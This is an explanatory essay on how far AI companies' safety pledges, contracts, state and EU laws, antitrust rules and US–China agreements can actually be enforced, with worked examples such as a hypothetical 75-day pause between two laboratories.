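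No outsider can hold Anthropic to any of this. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, and Anthropic can wait until the day a change takes effect to publish it. It published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some now think such commitments are worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it did not violate the policy's wording. But a rival would have been wrong to rely on Anthropic's old promise to pause.

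Anthropic nevertheless held back a model nine months later. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The delay was to last six weeks so that researchers could strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei said it could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

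Anthropic made explicit in April that its policy leaves it free to pause even when nothing obliges it to. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on news of the delay, so the delay may have cost it less than expected. A company can evidently show restraint without a binding promise. But Anthropic could have ended the delay after a week, and no rival could have gone to court to stop it.

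### When a broken pledge counts as deception

A company that misleads the public about its safety practices may break consumer protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Since the late 1990s, it has applied this rule to companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, and a safety framework is a similar kind of document.

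Most safety pledges are about the future, which makes them harder for the FTC to enforce. Suppose Alder advertises that it tests every model for 30 days, but actually tests for five. The FTC could act because Alder has made a false statement about what it does now. Suppose instead that Alder promises to pause if a model reaches a certain threshold, then changes its mind and says so. Alder has broken its word, but it has not deceived anyone if it meant the promise when it made it. To prove deception, the FTC would need evidence that Alder never intended to pause, or that it kept advertising the promise after dropping it.

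Deception law therefore punishes companies that secretly break their pledges, but mostly not those that openly withdraw them. Companies that wanted to strengthen their pledges could regularly publish statements that they had complied. A false statement would be easier to challenge because it would concern past conduct.

Even a successful case could take long enough for a developer to train several generations of models before facing a heavy penalty. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop the deception rather than a fine, though it can ask a court for a faster injunction. Heavy penalties tend to follow when a company violates the order. Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy claims, which became final in 2012, and paid $5 billion for violating it seven years later.

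Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, but others can sue under different laws. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law, and customers can sue under it if the deception cost them money or property. Investors can sue over false statements that caused them a loss. But skipping safety work may make a company more profitable until something goes wrong, so its investors may have no loss to sue over. Most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are neither customers nor investors, so they would have no claim under either law.

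### The White House accord

A joint pledge can at least assure each company that its rivals have promised the same thing. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino lists its four commitments. Each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that prevent it from entering other systems in unintended ways;
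2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The layers would make problems harder to miss. But none of them includes a level of risk above which a company must hold back a model, so the accord is mainly about supervision.

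President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Promises between companies can form a contract only if the companies intend them to have legal force. Signatories to a voluntary accord could easily argue that they had no such intention, so neither the government nor another signatory could expect to win a case for breach.

In October, the government set up a task force to oversee the accord and its wider AI policy. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that on 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate fixes. They are building a system for such reports, but did not discuss any new laws or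 rules at their first official meeting.

In December, the task force and the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is complying |

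These dates make some breaches easy to recognise, because by January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving it very little to examine. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies have no deadline for completing an audit and face no clear penalty for missing a date. The accord also does not define the "critical areas" that the controls are meant to monitor.

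The government still has some leverage. The FTC chairman helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so a company that falsely claimed to have met a deadline would be misleading an agency that can act against deception. The government could also use its export control powers, as it did against Anthropic in June, and act far faster than any court. But companies cannot rely on the government to use such powers against a rival that breaks the accord, because the accord does not oblige the government to do anything.

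The government also has no general power to stop a release. An executive order in June invited companies to give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the arrangement is voluntary and includes no authority to block a release.

### What a contract would add

If Alder and Birch put their 75-day wait into a signed contract, either could take the other to court for breaking it. If Alder used a new model for research during the wait, Birch could claim damages, but it would have to show how much it lost as a result. That would be hard to prove before Alder had released a product and taken customers from Birch.

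The deposit was meant to avoid this problem. Courts in the United States generally enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, but not if it is a punishment. Alder and Birch chose $3 billion to make cheating unprofitable. In the earlier example, where cheating was worth $2 billion and Birch had an 80% chance of noticing, a deposit under $2.5 billion would not have deterred Alder. If Birch's likely loss was only $1 billion, a judge might refuse to let it keep the deposit. English law is more flexible, because the sum may protect a legitimate interest beyond compensation so long as it is not out of all proportion to that interest. The two laboratories might therefore prefer English law to govern their contract.

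Birch might care more about stopping Alder than about the money. Within days, a court can order a company to stop if the harm would be hard to repair later. The laboratories could also agree to use a private arbitrator. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file. If Birch discovered the breach early, most of the 75-day wait would still remain.

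People outside a contract usually cannot enforce it unless the parties intended to give them that right, so Alder and Birch could agree to end the wait at any time. Competition law may also forbid two rivals from making such a contract.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, but their contract excluded AGI from those rights. The companies agreed to this years before either expected OpenAI to achieve AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when it had. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the control of a nonprofit rather than an investor.

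OpenAI had the power to decide when it had reached AGI, and it stood to gain from the decision because declaring AGI could have cut off Microsoft, its largest investor, from its best models. The Charter's definition of AGI also left plenty of room for dispute. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on an additional financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. That test would be easier to apply than the Charter's definition, but profit is a poor measure of danger, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might earn nothing.

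In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. They also reduced the effect a declaration would have. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, with safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

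The companies changed the contract again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technical progress, so reaching AGI no longer ends them. Ending the payments had been one of the clause's main remaining consequences. Microsoft's licence is also no longer exclusive.

Either company could have sued over the original clause, and both had reason to because so much money was at stake, so the clause was far more enforceable than the Charter. But the companies could also rewrite it by mutual agreement, and they did so as their technology improved and the clause began to threaten their business. The public had an interest in who controlled AGI but no right to object to the changes. Alder and Birch could protect their own trigger by requiring an outsider's consent to any change.

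### The Windfall Clause

Other contracts could make racing less tempting by spreading the winner's gains. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies make a binding promise, before they know whether they will succeed, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity.

The amount a company promised to pay would depend on its profits as a share of the world's economic output. Suppose that output is $100 trillion a year, and a company promises nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10% of output. It would owe nothing on an annual profit of $50 billion, and $209 billion on a profit of $2 trillion (1% of $900 billion plus 20% of $1 trillion). Most companies would never expect to pay, so signing early would cost them little and might earn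 them goodwill with employees and governments.

O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that American corporate law probably allows a company's directors to make such a promise, even though they are supposed to act in the shareholders' interests. Courts give directors wide discretion over charitable giving, and directors could reasonably think the goodwill was worth a small chance of a large payment.

A promise to donate may not be a contract unless the company receives something in return, perhaps a matching promise from its rivals. The contract should also name someone with the right to sue, such as a foundation set up to distribute the money. The company could still try to avoid payment by moving its profits to an affiliate that had not signed, or by spending them on more computing power. The foundation could sue only after the company had made the profits, and would have to challenge each attempt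 to avoid payment, possibly for years. If those profits came with a decisive advantage, the company might be able to ignore a court judgment against it.

OpenAI once had a comparable arrangement. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said the cap was meant to avoid an incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophic. It also cited the Charter's promise to assist a rival as part of the same structure. The 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept a large stake, so it would share the gains from an extraordinary success with investors.

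A windfall clause would weaken a company's motive to race only if the company, or people it cares about, could expect to receive some of the money even when it loses. The clause would not directly stop a risky deployment.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

The restructuring also led to an unusual contract between OpenAI and California. The state's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plans, and in return OpenAI accepted conditions on how it would govern itself. Neither can end the agreement without the other's consent.

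Under the memorandum, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. The attorney general's staff can meet senior company officials every quarter. OpenAI must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

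If OpenAI took away the committee's power, the attorney general could sue in San Francisco Superior Court and ask for an order to restore it. In an emergency, a judge could act within days. But the memorandum leaves it to the committee, not the attorney general, to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous, and it does not specify what level of risk should lead the committee to halt a release.

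Not for Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, counted 20 concessions to the two states in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and called the result a substantial improvement. But in a Philadelphia Inquirer article (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Delaware's conditions require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so the two boards could have mostly the same members.

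The arrangement also depended on OpenAI's origin as a charity, which gave the attorneys general power over it when it needed their cooperation to restructure. They would have no similar power over a developer that had always been an ordinary company.

### Laws in California, New York and Europe

Statutes bind all covered developers, including those that would never sign a pledge. The three most important statutes differ mainly in whether they can stop a deployment and how large their fines are.

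| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | Similar to California's | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
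| Can it stop a deployment? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Unlike a voluntary pledge, SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general does not have to show that a consumer lost money. Employees can sue the company themselves if it punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

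But the developer decides what goes into its framework. Anthropic keeps the documents it uses to comply with laws such as SB 53 separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so a promise in the policy, such as the one to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, may be missing from the framework that California can enforce. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes it riskier to break a promise quietly, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

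In an early dispute over SB 53, in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court, because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalty.

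New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law by removing the prohibition and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In return, New York gained an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers, and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

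The EU AI Act is the only one of the three under which a regulator can keep a model off the market. By default, its extra duties for models with "systemic risk" apply to models above its training compute threshold. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability or have the developer withdraw it. The maximum fine for a developer with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

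Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, and not to proceed with a model whose risks exceed that limit. This resembles the Seoul commitments, except that a regulator oversees compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter. Meta refused to sign the code, but must still comply with the act.

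The Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to gather evidence and hear the developer's side, and the developer could then appeal to the EU's courts. An order to withdraw a model could come sooner, but it would cover only the European market, so the developer could still sell the model elsewhere and use it in California to build the next one.

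## How antitrust law limits agreements between AI companies

The laws in California, New York and the EU bind each developer separately. Developers that make promises to one another risk breaking antitrust law, which protects competition. If Anthropic and OpenAI had taken David Sacks's advice and agreed not to build superintelligence, they might have broken the law, and his encouragement as a presidential adviser would not have protected them. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had kept up the price of petrol by buying the surplus, although the companies argued that federal officials had known and approved.

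### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal in themselves, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the companies cannot defend it by explaining their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A court would apply the rule of reason if Alder and Birch designed a biology test together, and would probably approve. An agreement on what to charge for their models would be illegal per se.

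Limiting output is in the first group because it raises prices, as price fixing does. If oil producers agree to pump less, the price of oil will rise even if they never discuss prices. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court that saw a pause as a limit on output would condemn it without considering its purpose.

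Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason even to limits on output, if they have little experience with the type of arrangement or if the product could not exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can play each other. The Supreme Court therefore used the rule of reason in 1984 to judge limits on televised college football, though it still struck them down. AI companies could fairly argue that courts have no experience with agreements to pause AI deployment, but they would struggle to argue that they need one another's cooperation to release a model.

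Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses. Suppose Alder and Birch together have 40 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a 75-day wait made the subscriptions worth 10% less. Each subscriber lost about $5, or $200 million in total, so the laboratories owe $600 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from either laboratory.

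### Safety as a defence

The companies would want to argue that their pause could prevent a disaster. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price, and the society argued that such competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so a court could not accept that it was too dangerous for one profession. A judge may therefore refuse to count safety as a benefit, even under the rule of reason.

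Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic, widely spread, and borne mostly by people who are not the companies' customers. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. A more convincing difference is that building codes and lawsuits can deal with bad bridges, while an AI disaster could be too large for anyone to compensate. That difference is a good reason for Congress to make an exception, but a judge could reply that this is Congress's job, not the court's. The companies might do better to argue that shared safety tests help competition, for example because customers buy more from an industry they trust.

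### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for pausing AI development. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
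3. Other developers learn of the failure. They also stop work on similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they meet set safety thresholds.

The third step, which requires rivals to stop too, is the most useful and the hardest to defend in court. A developer that had to pause alone would have a strong reason to hide a failed test, and it loses less by being honest if its rivals also have to stop. But those rivals may have to stop work on models that have not failed any test, because of an arrangement with a competitor. Alder and Birch's draft has no such step, since only the developer whose model meets a trigger has to wait. This makes their agreement narrower, but each has still promised a competitor to hold back its own products.

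Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, one of which is a legal requirement to pause. The other three depend on the developers.

Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because a breach of Section 1 requires an agreement, and a company that decides by itself to pause hasn't made one. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 would be lawful on this basis. But voluntary pausing has a poor record. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused.

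In a **pausing agreement**, developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, tell each other about any failure, and pause until the models meet the safety thresholds. This version carries the most antitrust risk because the contract openly limits what competitors will develop and sell.

AI developers could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells them when to pause. Because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, a court might treat these contracts as an agreement among the developers. In the 1990s, the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict their sales to discount warehouses, and several agreed on condition that their competitors did the same. The FTC treated this as an agreement among the toy makers, and an appeals court upheld its decision. Felstead thinks that an independent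 auditor and objective tests that leave no room for discretion would at least give the developers an argument for the rule of reason.

OpenAI's former promise to assist a rival close to building AGI raises the same problem. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) explains that OpenAI could lawfully decide by itself to stop competing. But OpenAI also promised to help the rival, which would presumably have to consent, and the two companies might then have an agreement to limit output. The promise avoided legal trouble because it was vague, which also made it hard to enforce.

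### Why a stronger agreement is easier to attack

A pause is more likely to hold if the parties commit to it, notify one another of failures, verify compliance and punish breaches. Felstead's central point, which applies to every version with a real commitment, is that each of these steps is also evidence that competitors have made an agreement. The written terms then show what they agreed. An agreement that does well on the first three tests (a clear definition of a breach, a good chance of noticing one and a heavy penalty) may therefore do worse on the fourth, lawfulness.

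The conflict is greatest if the court applies the per se rule, because proving the agreement is then enough to prove a violation. Under the rule of reason, some of the same features could help the companies, because a precise trigger, a fixed time limit and an independent auditor would suggest that they restricted competition no more than necessary. Vague terms would make an agreement harder to enforce without reducing the risk that a court finds it illegal.

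Doubt about the law also makes cheating more attractive, because a laboratory that broke its promise could try to keep its deposit by arguing that the promise was illegal. With evaluators in place, Alder's expected loss from cheating was $2.4 billion, against a gain of $2 billion. Alder cheats if the chance that a court would refuse to enforce the agreement is above one in six. At 20%, for example, the expected loss falls to $1.92 billion.

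A company's lawyers also have to consider how burdensome an antitrust lawsuit would be even if the company won. Felstead mentions years of litigation, further class actions, and state attorneys general, who need not follow the federal government's lead. Fear of such lawsuits may already discourage cooperation that is probably legal. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, and Felstead suggests they may have left out unreleased models because they were worried about regulators.

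### The subscribers' lawsuit

AI companies have been sued over much less than a signed agreement to pause development. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

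The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September, and leaders of the other three companies backed it the same day. Eastman (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* that the plaintiffs believe the coordination began months earlier.

The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding on safety among themselves. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could escape human control if profit-seeking companies do this. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has protected competitors who jointly lobby the government, even for laws that would reduce competition.

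The court does not appear to have ruled on the case yet. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to do something, and a chief executive who praises a rival's essay has not obviously promised anything. To win damages, they will also have to show that the agreement cost subscribers money. But making an agreement in public does not make it lawful. If the companies later slowed down at about the same time, the plaintiffs could use the chief executives' statements from September to argue that the delay, which would be harmless by itself, was evidence of an agreement.

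### Do the companies need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he proposes is "legally challenging" and needs government support. He asks the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies don't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work on safety. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks they have more freedom than the debate suggests. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

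Altman is probably right about most safety work. The companies can test one another's models, report incidents and admit evaluators with little legal risk, as long as they do not exchange prices, release dates or other commercial plans. A joint limit on the speed of progress, which Amodei's plan includes, carries more legal risk. A waiver that covered only conversations would let the companies discuss such a limit but not adopt it.

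The request has met with suspicion in Washington. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The worry is that regulation could keep new competitors out while an exemption let the existing ones stop competing with each other. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is far broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and propose a way to organise safety talks without an exemption.

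Gold (2026), in *Senators sought AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before the September debate.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that slow AI development for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought government guidance would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One panellist pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that reduced competition. In 1969, for example, the US government accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case.

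Another expert objected to weighing safety against competition, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it, the agencies lack the expertise, and advocates of other social goals would soon ask for the same treatment. But if nobody may weigh safety, a pause that clearly reduces competition has little chance under the rule of reason, and guidance could do little to help it.

### Four possible remedies

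The main proposals differ in whether they would cover a joint pause and who could still challenge it.

| Remedy | Who provides it | Would it cover a joint pause? | Who could still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Only by saying how the agencies would judge one | States, private plaintiffs and, if they change their minds, the agencies |
| Advance review of a specific plan | Justice Department or FTC | Possibly, if the agency approves of the plan | The same |
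| Exemption | Congress | Yes, if the text includes pauses | Only those the text allows |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress | Yes | Nobody, over the required pause itself |

New guidance could come soonest. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, voted against withdrawing them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* reported in July 2026 that the agencies were working on an update.

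The old guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to do harm. A research project could qualify if at least three other independent efforts could take its place. Even if the agencies applied that condition to pauses, it would protect only the least useful ones. If two of five frontier developers paused, the pause might qualify because three would remain, but those three would continue development. A pause by all five would not qualify, because no independent efforts would remain. New guidance would need another way to distinguish a safety pause from a cartel, such as requiring an independent test and a fixed end date.

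**Advance review** would suit Alder and Birch because they have a written plan they could send to the Justice Department. The department would reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that companies have avoided asking because they fear the department will decline to say. Even a favourable reply would reflect only the department's intentions at the time. A review that took a year could also outlast the models it was about, but the agencies can move quickly. In 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 health projects within seven days.

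An exemption from antitrust law would protect companies more firmly, but existing laws are poor models for one that covers a pause. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research projects by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that reduce a specific risk, provided that the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar law for AI would let a laboratory warn its rivals about a dangerous capability, but would probably not let them agree to pause.

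The president may be able to shield AI companies from antitrust claims without a new statute. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies when the agreements help national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The companies would be protected only if the president wanted the agreement, and Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development.

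**A legal duty** would solve the antitrust problem most completely. If a statute required every developer to stop at a capability threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with rivals. This is one advantage of putting Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait into legislation. A regulator could also punish a developer that ignored the duty, while an antitrust exemption would leave enforcement to the companies that signed the agreement. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. An exemption is better if legislators trust companies to write the terms but doubt they would keep them without a contract.

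### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans companies from making agreements that restrict competition. But it has an exception that American law lacks, which lets companies defend an agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

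The European Commission has used this exception to approve a limit on output. In a decision published in 2000, it allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines. AI companies could make a similar argument for a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, since their customers would be among the people protected. They would find it harder to prove that the pause was necessary and that enough competition remained.

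The exception does not protect companies that agree to do less for the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI laboratories that agreed not to exceed a certain level of safety could be penalized similarly.

Companies normally must judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exception, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue if they are wrong. An American exemption would not bind the Commission, so a developer with $50 billion in revenue could pause legally in the United States and still risk a fine of up to $5 billion in Europe.

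## Agreements between states

Developers that pause because a statute requires it are safe from antitrust claims, and a treaty could oblige the United States and China to pass matching statutes. A company that ignored such a statute would be taken to court, but the pressure on a government to honor the treaty would be much weaker.

### What binds a state

A treaty creates duties under international law, but a political declaration does not. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate. The declaration did not require any of them to take any specific action.

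A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and most arms treaties let a party leave. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed either country to withdraw on three months' notice if it judged for itself that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, or 67 votes if every senator votes. Political agreements need no vote, so they are quicker to reach, but the next president can drop them just as quickly.

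No court can compel a great power to honour an agreement. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. When Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, the United States vetoed the resolution. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's sweeping claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to accept the ruling.

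A treaty can still discourage cheating. It gives the parties a common text to judge each other by, and if one commits a serious breach, the others may generally suspend their own duties.

### Why companies need a domestic law too

OpenAI and DeepSeek would not be parties to a treaty between their governments. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned a man on death row whose conviction the International Court of Justice had ordered American courts to review. The US Supreme Court accepted that the United States had a duty under international law to obey the order, but held that Texas did not have to comply unless Congress passed a law requiring it.

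Some treaties deal with this problem directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention prohibits. The United States joined in April 1997 and passed a law to do this in October 1998. The law also weakened the convention by letting the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

A treaty on AI would need laws requiring companies to register their chips, seek approval for large training runs and admit foreign inspectors. If Congress again took 18 months to pass them, developers could train several more generations of models. The parties could avoid this by agreeing that the treaty would take effect only once both countries had passed their laws.

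China's government can instruct its developers without passing a public statute. Chinese companies might therefore comply with an agreement sooner, but American officials would have fewer published rules and court cases to help them judge whether the companies had complied.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

So far the United States and China have mainly agreed to talk. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a formal AI dialogue and an emergency line for safety incidents. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Bessent hoped the two sides would work out protocols for runaway AI agents and non-state attackers. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counted these talks as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations.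 Officials had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024, to discuss AI risks.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the plan in Washington later that week. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House text, which is only a few lines long. Under it, the countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for incidents. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's version, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses the term AI.

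The texts leave out most of what an official would need to know in an emergency. The White House did not say what counts as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

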